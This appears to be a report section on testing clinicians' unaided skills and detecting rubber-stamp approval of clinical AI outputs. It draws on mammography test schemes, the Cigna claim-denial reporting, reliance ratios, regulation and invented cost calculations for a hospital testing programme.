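British breast screening shows that a health service can regularly test clinicians on set cases. In the PERFORMS scheme, everyone who reads screening mammograms examines sets of 60 difficult cases and records their decisions. Expert radiologists check that the cases are suitable. According to Loughborough University's *PERFORMS*, Public Health England implemented the online version nationally in 2015, and it is compulsory for every UK practitioner.

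Chen and James (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared 452 readers' test results with their work in the clinic. Test scores correlated with the matching measures in real screening. Readers the scheme had identified as low-scoring outliers detected 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others.

Clinical records alone would rarely be enough to detect that small difference in one reader. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would find about 36 cancers instead of 39 or 40, but chance alone moves the yearly count by about six. Detecting such a shortfall reliably would take roughly 25 years of one person's work. A test set avoids this problem by including many cancers in a few hours of reading.

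PERFORMS also has enough cases to assess individual readers. Even if the reliability of a single case were 0.10, 60 cases would give a reliability of 0.87, and reading one mammogram is probably more like reading another than diagnosing chest pain is like diagnosing a rash. General medicine would need a broader set of cases, and more of them, to be as reliable. PERFORMS does not by itself measure the effect of AI, but a screening service about to introduce AI could use it to do so by keeping the software out of the test and comparing readers who had started using AI with readers still waiting for it.

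### AI-off sessions and paired examination stations

Two letters responding to Budzyń and colleagues recommend AI-off periods. Levartovsky and Kopylov also want endoscopy trainees to take structured tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that the practice could take place in simulation as well as in the clinic, and that hospitals should audit performance with and without AI separately. Neither letter includes a test of whether AI-off practice preserves skill. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning trainees to different amounts of it and giving them all the same unaided test a few months later.

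Examinations could also measure how well candidates reason both with and without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a proposal by Anderson and Zaza to pair the two kinds of task. Medical schools already use examinations in which candidates move between short stations, each with a different case. In a paired version, candidates would have the AI at some stations and not at others. Random assignment would decide which cases each candidate faced with the AI, so that the easier cases didn't all end up in the same condition. The stations without AI should come first, because candidates might otherwise reuse what the AI had just told them.

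*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* calls the gap between a candidate's scores with and without AI the tool-removal cost, and warns that it measures what the tool contributes now, not a loss of skill. A resident who scores 90% with AI and 70% without it may have improved from 60% unaided the year before. If a better model raised the score with AI to 95%, the gap would widen even though the resident had not changed, so the unaided score is the one to follow over time.

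Case specificity also limits short examinations. Vaughan, Orrock and Grace (2017), in *Reliability of a viva assessment of clinical reasoning*, studied an oral examination of osteopathy students that had five ten-minute stations. If a single case has a reliability of 0.10, five stations together have a reliability of only 0.36, and splitting them between AI-on and AI-off would make each score even less reliable. Such an examination could be used to compare one year's residents with the next, but it should not be used to decide whether an individual resident passes.

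The specialty boards that certify physicians already test far more people than a single hospital could. Whether their results measure unaided reasoning depends on whether they allow AI and how well they enforce a ban. A supervised examination without devices could provide a useful baseline. A take-home assessment with reference materials is much weaker evidence, even if the rules forbid AI, since about a quarter of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's second pilot ignored an explicit warning not to use it. A board that allows AI measures assisted performance, and would need a separate section without AI to test unaided reasoning.

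## Telling judgment from click-through approval

Unlike AI-off tests, planted errors and interviews, approval logs take up no extra clinician time, because the software already records every output that a clinician signs. But a hospital can't detect click-through approval (signing without forming a judgment) by counting signatures, because a physician who checked an output and agreed leaves the same record as one who never looked.

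### What an agreement rate leaves open

Let $q$ be the share of cases in which a clinician would have reached the AI's answer without seeing it. In the remaining cases the clinician would have disagreed, and $r$ is the share of those in which they give way and approve the AI's answer. The agreement rate in the log is then

$$A = q + (1-q)r.$$

Very different clinicians can have the same rate.

| Invented example, per 1,000 cases | Dr Hale | Dr Moss |
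|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed anyway | 900 | 700 |
| Would have disagreed but gave way | 50 of 100 | 250 of 300 |
| Disagreed and changed the output | 50 | 50 |
| Agreement in the log | 95% | 95% |

Dr Moss gave way five times as often as Dr Hale, but the log doesn't record this difference. A hospital that knew $q$ could calculate $r = (A-q)/(1-q)$. To learn $q$, it has to find out what clinicians decide before they see the AI's output, either through silent deployment or by collecting prior answers, which are decisions clinicians record before the output appears.

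Suppose clinicians agree with the AI's output in 85% of 500 cases where it is hidden from them, and approve 95% of its outputs when they can see them. They are then giving way in about 67% of disagreements. The 85% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true rate of giving way could be anywhere from 58% to 72%. The hospital would have to repeat the measurement after a software update or if clinicians' unaided reasoning changed.

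Giving way is still not the same as clicking through. If a clinician signs a share $c$ of outputs unread, and the AI persuades them in a share $p$ of the disagreements they do read, then

$$r = c + (1-c)p.$$

An $r$ of 50% could come from a clinician who skips half of the outputs and never changes their mind about the others, or from one who reads everything and finds the AI convincing half of the time. The second clinician may be right to give way, since the AI may be correct. Other log entries can help show whether a clinician looked at the output. To tell whether they were right to give way, evaluators need the answer they gave before seeing the AI's and an independent check of the case.

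### Counting overrides

The simplest log measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that clinicians reject or change. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. *Learning from Disagreement* argues that an override is valuable information, because a clinician who knows the patient has weighed the recommendation and preferred another action. Most people instead treat such figures as proof that the alerts are poor.

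An override reflects judgment only if the clinician weighed the advice first. Closing every alert by reflex also produces a high override rate, so a high rate can be a sign of click-through too. Reflexive clicking tends to raise the override rate for alerts, which are usually quicker to dismiss than to act on, and lower it for drafts, which are quicker to approve than to rewrite. A target for overrides would also be easy to game, since a clinician could meet it by rejecting a few harmless suggestions each week.

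Penda Health's test of the AI Consult program in Nairobi used a measure that is more informative than a raw override count because it is linked to the quality of care. Korom and colleagues tracked the share of visits that ended with a serious warning still showing, which they call the "left in red" rate. They also checked the program's colour-coded severity levels against physicians' ratings and found that the two corresponded.

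The differences between clinicians were as useful as the average. Those who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged. A clinic-wide average could have hidden these clinicians. But a clinician can have a good reason to leave a warning unresolved, and can also clear one by typing whatever the program expects, so a supervisor would still have to read some of the records.

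### 1.2 seconds per case

Viewing time is the time between opening an output and signing it. The best-known case in which viewing time alone indicated click-through approval comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, a large US insurer. Cigna's software checked whether the diagnosis code on a bill was on a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay for that test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

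One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Even at one minute each, the reviews would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said 50 cases took ten seconds. Former employees also said the doctors saw no patient records.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described the process as simple code matching, without AI or an algorithm, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said the review takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care. A longer reply from Cigna adds that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those where the codes don't match. In a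 court filing, Cigna (2025) again denied that the system was an algorithm, after the court had dismissed some of the legal claims against the company.

The review times show the same thing whether or not the software counts as AI. The 94% doesn't change that either, because the dispute is about how doctors reviewed the denials. Cigna's better defence is that a doctor may have little to judge when the insurance covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the codes don't match. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and many US states require a doctor to review a denial made on medical grounds. Reading the file could also have changed some decisions. One patient spent months appealing the denial of a $350 vitamin D test before an outside doctor read his record and found the test had been necessary.

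Time was decisive here because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Most clinical approvals take long enough to be ambiguous. An experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds to recognise a normal scan, and a physician who answers the phone may leave a draft open for ten minutes without reading it. Approval times can therefore identify some outputs that nobody read, but they can't confirm that a physician read the rest. For example, suppose a physician signs a 300-word draft after eight seconds. Reading it at an ordinary pace would take over a minute, so the hospital could safely count it as not read in full.

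Managers can also distort the measure by setting targets. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a US physicians' organisation, describes Cigna dashboards with a handling time of four minutes for approving expensive care in advance. One interviewee recalled medical directors complaining that they couldn't do the job well in that time. If a hospital instead rewarded long viewing times, physicians would probably leave more windows open without reading them.

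### Edits, opened records and eye movements

An edited draft is fairly good evidence that someone read at least part of it, but weaker evidence of judgment, because physicians in the patient-message study edited several faulty drafts without removing the error. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a study in which physicians also rated how clinically significant their own edits were. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed messages to patients, corrected them if necessary and decided whether there was enough information to send them, without knowing whether the AI or another clinician had carried out the consultation.

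Physicians' ratings of their own edits distinguish a corrected dose from a friendlier greeting, but physicians who want to look careful can overrate a trivial change. Independent raters could compare the draft with the final version instead. An unedited draft remains ambiguous, since the physician may have approved it without review or judged it good enough to send.

Hospitals can also log whether the clinician opened the scan, the laboratory result or the cited article before signing. Cigna's doctors did not open the files, which was at least as revealing as their speed. But a hospital relying on this log would misjudge a physician who had seen the result on the ward an hour earlier, and anyone can open a file without reading it. The log also wouldn't show the judgment of physicians who catch an error without going back to the data, as those in the intensive-care simulation by Festor and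 colleagues seem to have done.

Eye tracking comes closer to recording attention, and in that simulation it detected a response to the unsafe doses. But people can look at a number without thinking about it, and few clinicians would wear eye-tracking glasses every day.

These measures are more useful when a hospital looks at how they vary from case to case. Suppose one clinician opens the chart before signing 30% of outputs, at the same rate whether or not the output fits the patient. Another opens it for 20% of the outputs that fit and 80% of those that don't. The first clinician seems to be checking out of habit, while the second seems to be using judgment. The second pattern would also be hard to fake, because a clinician would have to recognise the doubtful outputs to open the right charts.

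### Prior answers and two reliance ratios

A prior answer reveals directly whether the clinician changed their mind. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a design from research on human advisers. A person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. Researchers who know the correct answer can calculate two ratios:

$$\text{correct switching} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

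$$\text{correct holding} = \frac{\text{cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

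In an invented example, a clinician decides 100 cases that each have two possible answers, so whenever the clinician and the AI disagree, one of them is right.

| Invented example | Cases | Clinician switches | Clinician holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed from the start | 70 | – | – |
| Disagreed, AI right | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| Disagreed, AI wrong | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The final agreement rate is 97%. Correct switching is 22 out of 24 (0.92), and correct holding is 1 out of 6 (0.17). In the earlier formula, $q$ is 70% and $r$, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction, is 27 out of 30 (90%).

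After seeing the AI's advice, this clinician corrected 22 wrong answers and changed 5 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 17. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have corrected 24 and made 6 wrong, a net gain of 18, so the clinician's review of the advice did not improve the total.

Neither ratio means much alone, because someone who always switches scores 1 for correct switching and 0 for correct holding. It is more useful to compare how often a person switches when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong, just as $d'$ compares hits with false alarms. Here the figures are 92% and 83%, so the clinician barely distinguished good advice from bad. That conclusion is shaky because it depends on six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for correct holding runs from below 1% to 64%. Estimating that rate to within 10 points either way would take about 54 cases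 of this kind, or roughly 900 cases in all.

The same comparison changes the reading of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, correct switching was 30% and correct holding 72%. These people therefore switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (28%) as when it was right (30%), so they seem to have mostly stuck with their first answer regardless of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

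A second group also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. They switched in 39% of cases where the AI was right and 31% where it was wrong, so the highlighting may have helped them a little. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than on their own, at about 55% correct.

Clinicians have rarely taken part in experiments that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty collected participants' answers before showing them the AI's, but 20 of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers. Raees and Papangelis warn that agreement and switch fractions, each reported in eight studies, don't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

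Some AI errors leave no clue that anyone could notice, so two perfect ratios would be an unrealistic target. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer one. It calculates the best result anyone could get by combining people's own predictions with the AI's advice, then compares people's actual decisions with that result.

The ratios also exclude errors that the clinician and the AI share. A clinician who had learned the AI's mistakes would agree with it from the start, and those cases would count in neither ratio. Prior answers can reveal such mis-skilling only if someone also checks the cases where the clinician and the AI agreed.

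### AI as first or second opinion

A clinician can give a prior answer only if the AI's opinion comes second, and that order may affect the quality of care. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians working on written cases. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the physician's. The AI gave its opinion first for 27 physicians. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as search engines and medical references, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them.

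Physicians scored 85% with the AI as a first opinion, 82% with it as a second opinion, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6).

The 75% comes from the answers the second-opinion group gave before seeing the AI's opinion, since no separate group worked without AI. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes anything these physicians gained from looking at the case again. They also knew that the AI's opinion was coming, so they may have tried less hard on their first answers. A group that revised its answers without AI would have shown how much of the rise was due to the AI.

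Prior answers revealed harm that a final score would have hidden. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, scores rose in 52 of the second-opinion cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). The same count isn't possible for the first-opinion group, because there is no record of what those physicians would have decided alone. Yet that group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the second-opinion group on these decisions (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), so asking for a prior answer may lower scores.

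One possible reason is that the physicians influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed the model to ignore the physician's answers. Such copying would also inflate $q$, because the physician and the AI would seem to have agreed independently. The software should therefore produce and store its answer before it receives the clinician's.

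Asking physicians to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure, because someone who would normally click through now has to think about the case. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, designs that make people engage with a problem before accepting advice, among the methods that have improved reliance on AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first added about a minute to cases that otherwise took ten and a half minutes. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a minute and a half and became statistically significant when the researchers left out physicians who had not followed the instructions.

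A hospital could avoid much of this problem by requesting prior answers in a random sample of cases. Suppose clinicians' prior answers match the AI's in 70% of the sampled cases, and their final answers match it in 91%. In ordinary cases, where nobody requests a prior answer, their final answers match it in 97%. Because the sample is random, the 70% match rate estimates $q$ for both kinds of case. Clinicians therefore give way in 70% of disagreements when they have had to commit to an answer first, and in 90% when they haven't. The 90% describes their everyday behaviour, and measuring it disturbs only the sampled cases. The method works only if clinicians can't predict which cases will require a prior answer, and if they try as hard in those cases as they would without any AI.

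### Rules that rest on a signature

Regulators often rely on a clinician's approval without asking for evidence of the judgment behind it. In the United States, delegates representing the 70 state medical and osteopathic boards adopted the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (FSMB, 2024). It says that a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be ready to give a rationale, and that following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. It also says that failing to apply human judgment to any AI output violates the physician's professional duties.

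The policy forbids click-through approval, but a board would find it hard to prove that it had happened. A physician who never looked can produce a rationale later, from the AI's own explanation if necessary. Agreeing with the AI also takes less paperwork, because physicians who depart from its advice should document their reasons, while those who follow it need only be prepared to give them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a low standard, since planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial despite their AI training. Article 14 does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch.

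It also doesn't apply to hospitals' AI yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The European Union's amending text exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also change the list in Annex I as part of a reform of medical device law, so the rules for medical AI may change again.

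A rule can also require a physician's approval only for a trial period. In a hypothetical case, a regulator lets an AI prescribe skin treatments if a physician approves each of its first 100 prescriptions and then checks a sample of the rest.

How much those first 100 approvals show about the AI's accuracy depends on how carefully the physician checks them. If a reviewer who catches every error finds none in 100 prescriptions, the AI's true error rate is probably below about 3%. If the reviewer would catch only 40% of errors, the rate could be as high as about 7.5%. The record would be far more informative if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, at least for some patients.

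### Whether to keep the clinician in the loop

Some physicians think clinicians can't do what rules of this kind require. In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the approach shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that it depends on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct a complex AI system. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician review.

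In their example, an endocrinologist sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to needless and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, justifying the lack of a biopsy and reassuring the patient. If the AI is right, the doctor may be liable for the delay.

A high agreement rate may also include cases where the endocrinologist looked carefully, reached the right answer and still deferred to the AI because disagreeing was too risky. Viewing time and opened records would not reveal this, but a prior answer would, provided that the doctor felt safe recording it. A doctor who expects lawyers to read the entry may write something noncommittal, so a hospital that wants honest prior answers should keep them out of disciplinary files as far as the law allows.

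The World Medical Association holds that the physician should make the final decision and keep ultimate clinical responsibility. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the American College of Physicians wants independent clinical judgment to govern the use of AI and wants deskilling prevented. There are good practical reasons to keep the physician in charge. A patient needs someone who can answer questions and stop a treatment, and the AI may lack information that the physician learned at the bedside. Human review also catches some errors, as it did in the intensive-care simulation.

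*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a compromise in which physicians would still sign off on important decisions, but hospitals would be responsible for testing and monitoring the AI, and developers for its design and known limitations. The amount of checking would depend on the risk. A draft note would need a quick review for errors and omissions. A list of possible diagnoses would need independent reasoning before the physician accepted or rejected it, and a chemotherapy dose would need a written attestation and sometimes a second reviewer. Hospitals would also monitor overrides and the ways clinicians bypass the checks.

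This addresses much of the BMJ critique, because it stops treating the physician as the only safeguard and saves the physician's attention for the decisions that need it most. However, the proposal has no trial data. Requiring patient-specific details in the written attestations should discourage stock phrases, but a language model can supply those details too. A hospital using this approach would still need prior answers from a sample of cases to check whether the attestations reflected the physicians' own judgment.

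## Running the tests in a hospital

Testing takes time that clinicians could spend with patients, so a hospital should first decide which unaided skills its physicians still need, since they can probably do without some.

### Which skills to keep

Nabil Chehade's example of open surgery suggests that better technology can make some skills unnecessary. Assisted care can also be better than what it replaces. The strongest example is MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial whose final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Slightly fewer cancers were found between screening rounds with AI (1.55 against 1.76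 per 1,000 women), although that difference could be due to chance.

Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Even so, a screening service that switched off the AI so its radiologists could practice without it would probably miss cancers.

The case for keeping unaided skills is that physicians need them to catch the AI's errors, work through outages and teach. MASAI doesn't contradict this, because it enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, when most of the radiologists had presumably learned to read without AI. The trial can't show how well the same system would work with radiologists who had used AI for ten years or trained with it. The AI also sent examinations with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist instead of two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast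 cancer screening* explains, so that radiologist was the only human check.

According to Tanner, Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a health summit that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable" and asked how to train the next generation. Hospitals also need people who are skilled without the AI to check it, because an expert who has come to rely on the software is a poor judge of cases where it disagrees with a radiologist.

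Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American, hopes that people who know about skill loss will think about which skills to maintain and which to outsource. In medicine, individual physicians shouldn't make this choice alone, because a bad choice harms patients. A hospital can stop maintaining a skill if the tool's failures are obvious and there is time to find someone who still has the skill. For example, a surgeon knows when a robot has stopped working and can often call a colleague, but a radiologist who relies on software to find lung nodules gets no warning when it misses one.

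### What lost skill costs

A calculation with invented numbers helps to weigh the two views. Physicians who have never used the AI are right in 920 of 1,000 decisions. The AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000. Physicians using it for the first time accept all its correct outputs and catch 20 of its errors, so they are right in 970. After long use, they catch only 10 errors, and their accuracy without the AI has fallen from 92% to 86%. The AI is unavailable 2% of the time.

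| Invented example, per 1,000 decisions | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| First-time benefit while the AI is available (98% of 50) | +49.0 |
| Lower unaided accuracy during outages (6% of 20) | −1.2 |
| AI errors that physicians no longer catch (98% of 10) | −9.8 |
| Net gain compared with never having the AI | +38.0 |

The hospital is still much better off with the AI. Physicians' lost skill results in 11 fewer correct decisions, and nearly all of that loss occurs while the AI is running. A hospital that tested physicians only with the AI off would therefore measure the decline that causes the smaller part of this loss and could miss the decline that causes the larger part.

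More generally, let $u$ be the share of time the AI is unavailable and $d$ the fall in unaided accuracy. Let $G$ be the first-time benefit and $L$ the number of AI errors that physicians no longer catch, both per 1,000 decisions. The net gain is

$$N = (1-u)(G-L) - 1000\,u\,d.$$

With the other figures unchanged, outages would do more harm than missed errors only if the AI were unavailable more than about 14% of the time. The AI would stop being worthwhile if it were unavailable 40% of the time.

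The calculation's main weakness is that it counts every mistake as equally serious. The hospital would be better off without the AI if each of the 11 lost decisions did more than about four and a half times the harm that each of the 49 gained decisions prevented. That could happen if the losses were missed cancers and the gains were minor corrections.

### When the AI fails for one group of patients

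The balance changes if the AI often fails for one group of patients and nobody notices. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 decisions concern X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, and the AI is wrong on half of those but still wrong on only 5% of the others. Physicians catch the same share of its errors in both groups, and there are no outages.

| Invented example, correct decisions | Never had the AI | With AI, catching 40% of errors | With AI, catching 20% of errors |
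|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients (900) | 828 | 873 | 864 |
| Bedside X-rays (100) | 92 | 70 | 60 |
| All patients (1,000) | 920 | 943 | 924 |

When physicians' skills have weakened, the AI's overall benefit almost disappears, and patients with bedside X-rays get the right decision 60% of the time instead of 92%. Average accuracy is still slightly higher than before the AI arrived, so a hospital that tracked only that would see no problem.

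Preserving physicians' skill would help these patients but would not be enough, because physicians would have to catch 84% of the AI's errors on bedside X-rays to do as well as they did without it. The hospital therefore has to check the AI's accuracy separately for each group of patients and switch it off for any group where it does badly.

Such failures are harder to notice when the AI should have raised an alert and didn't. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They point out that the incident report would then record the physician's oversight but not the AI's contribution. They describe the idea as untested, though the British breast-screening experiment comes close to a test. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, readers found it far less often than they did without AI.

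Karraz and Shahin also argue that asking for a prior answer can't prevent this problem, because there is no recommendation to prompt the request. That is true if the software asks only when it has found something. If it asks for prior answers on a random sample of all X-rays, the sample will include some with no alert.

### A programme for chest X-rays

A hypothetical hospital group has 40 radiologists who read chest X-rays, and it has bought software that marks suspicious areas and labels each X-ray normal or abnormal. A random half of the radiologists get the software at launch and the rest get it a year later, so the second half can serve as the comparison group.

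The hours below are based on an assumed reading time of two and a half minutes per test X-ray. Readers took about that long per mammogram in a study described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations for breast imaging. Chest X-rays may be quicker to read.

| Step (invented figures) | Work involved | Clinician hours | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tests | Three experts agree on answers for 160 X-rays | 20 | What is the right answer to each test case? |
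| Baseline before launch | 40 radiologists read 60 X-rays each | 100 | How well do they read before anyone has the AI? |
| Silent deployment | Two experts check 300 X-rays | 25 | For which patients does the AI fail? |
| Prior answers | 20 AI users answer first on 100 X-rays each; two experts check 200 of these | 50 | How often do radiologists give way, and are they right to? |
| AI-off test after a year | 40 radiologists read 60 new X-rays each | 100 | Has use of the AI lowered unaided performance? |
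| Seeded errors in simulation | 40 radiologists read 40 X-rays each, 10 with wrong AI output | 67 | Has use of the AI made them worse at catching its errors? |
| Review of the results | Five people meet for two hours | 10 | Should the hospital act? |

The total is 372 hours, roughly a fifth of one full-time post for a year, or about nine hours per radiologist. The baseline, the AI-off test and the simulation take 267 of these hours, and the prior answers take 50. If each prior answer adds a minute, as in Everett and colleagues' trial, about 33 of those 50 hours are the radiologists' time and about 17 are the experts' checks.

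The baseline has to come before the launch. The silent deployment should too, so that the hospital can restrict the software before it affects anyone's decisions. The AI-off test should come before the simulation, because otherwise the waiting radiologists would see the AI's output before their unaided test.

For the silent deployment, the experts could check 30 randomly chosen X-rays from each of ten patient groups, defined by age, existing lung disease or type of machine. Thirty X-rays per group are enough to distinguish an error rate of 50% from one of 5%, but not 10% from 5%. Detecting smaller differences would require checking far more X-rays, so the hospital should concentrate on the groups where an error would do the most harm.

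In the simulation, each half of the radiologists has 200 chances to catch an error. If the waiting radiologists catch 40% and those who have used the AI for a year catch about 27% or less, the hospital would have at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both halves will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would in daily work, because a quarter of the simulation's outputs are wrong. The comparison is still fair, since both see the same share of errors. The hospital should also count how often each half rejects correct outputs, to distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion of the AI.

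### A rule for acting on a decline

The hospital should write its rule for responding to the results before the first ones arrive, while nobody has a reason to argue for a convenient threshold. If radiologists read about 80% of test X-rays correctly, the difference between the AI users' change in unaided score and the other half's has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The hospital could order a retest whenever the AI users' change is at least 3 points worse than the others'.

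This rule would trigger a needless retest by chance about 10% of the time and would miss a true fall of 6 points about as often. These figures assume that the AI affects all radiologists equally. If the effect varies between radiologists, both errors would be more common. A stricter threshold would save some testing hours but let more real declines continue for another year.

If the second test confirms the decline, the hospital may not need to withdraw the AI. In the earlier calculation, the AI was still worth having after unaided accuracy had fallen by 6 points. Regular practice without the AI, feedback on missed findings, or showing the AI's output later would be more proportionate. The hospital could assign these measures at random to find out which works. A fall in the ability to catch errors deserves a faster response because it affects patients every day.

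The hospital loses its comparison group when the second half of its radiologists get the software. After that, it can only compare its radiologists with their own baseline or with radiologists elsewhere who don't have the software yet. Hospitals that plan to introduce the same product on different dates could share the test X-rays, which would give each of them a comparison group for longer.

### Withholding a useful tool from patients

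Most of the programme doesn't make patients' care worse, because the radiologists take the tests on stored X-rays. Making half of the radiologists wait a year for the AI is harder to justify. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so delaying a similar tool for 10,000 women would mean about 14 fewer cancers found at screening.

Few tools have evidence that strong. AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy trials, but the American College of Gastroenterology (2025) notes that detection of advanced growths rose only slightly (12.7% with AI, 11.5% without). In a 2025 guideline, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software, citing very low certainty about its impact. When experts are this unsure, a staggered introduction is easy to defend. Hospitals often introduce software in stages for practical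 reasons too.

If a tool has a proven benefit, patients can have the AI's help even when the radiologist doesn't see its results. In ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The hospital in the example could do the same for its waiting radiologists by having a colleague review X-rays that only the AI had flagged. Correct warnings would then not go unread, as they can in silent deployment. The reviews would take extra reading time, and the waiting radiologists should not hear about the AI's findings during the study, or they would no longer be a valid comparison group.

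### Better behaviour under observation and teaching to the test

Radiologists may try harder than usual when they know they are being measured. Both halves have the same reason to do so in the AI-off test, so much of the extra effort cancels out in the comparison. But the test can miss a decline in effort during ordinary work, so the hospital also needs measurements from daily practice, such as prior answers or test X-rays hidden in the normal queue.

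Test scores are also only loosely related to daily work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared 447 British mammography readers' scores in the PERFORMS test scheme with three years of their screening records. It divided the readers into four groups by their real cancer detection and recall rates. Readers with high detection rates scored significantly better on the tests than readers who did poorly on both measures. But the grouping explained only about 4% of the variation in test scores, by a rough calculation from the published statistics. Such a test is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for predicting how one person performs at work.

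Readers who are tested repeatedly may also learn what scores well. In 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce unnecessary recalls for further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*, report that 409 readers examined the set and that 317 took the ordinary tests both before and after it. They found a significantly lower recall rate afterwards. This is an improvement if readers became better at recognising harmless findings, but readers can also lower their recall rate by becoming less suspicious of everything, and would then miss more cancers.

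*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* shows the opposite pattern. Among 41 readers, those with higher sensitivity on the test improved more at detecting cancer in practice (a correlation of 0.69), while those with higher specificity improved less (−0.53). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a greater willingness to recall patients. These correlations can't establish that taking the test caused the later changes in detection.

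A hospital can limit teaching to the test by using new X-rays each year, covering the full range of findings, and scoring false alarms as well as misses. Some learning from the test is desirable if it also helps physicians read other X-rays. But it distorts the measurement if only the AI users receive feedback, because their scores would then rise for a reason unrelated to the AI.

### Discipline and lawsuits

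Radiologists will be reluctant to cooperate if a poor score can end their careers. They would have a good argument against using the scores that way, since the change in one radiologist's score between two sets of 60 X-rays has a margin of error of about 14 points. The hospital should give individual results only to the radiologist and an educational supervisor, and report averages to managers. A very low score would still need following up, because patients may be at risk.

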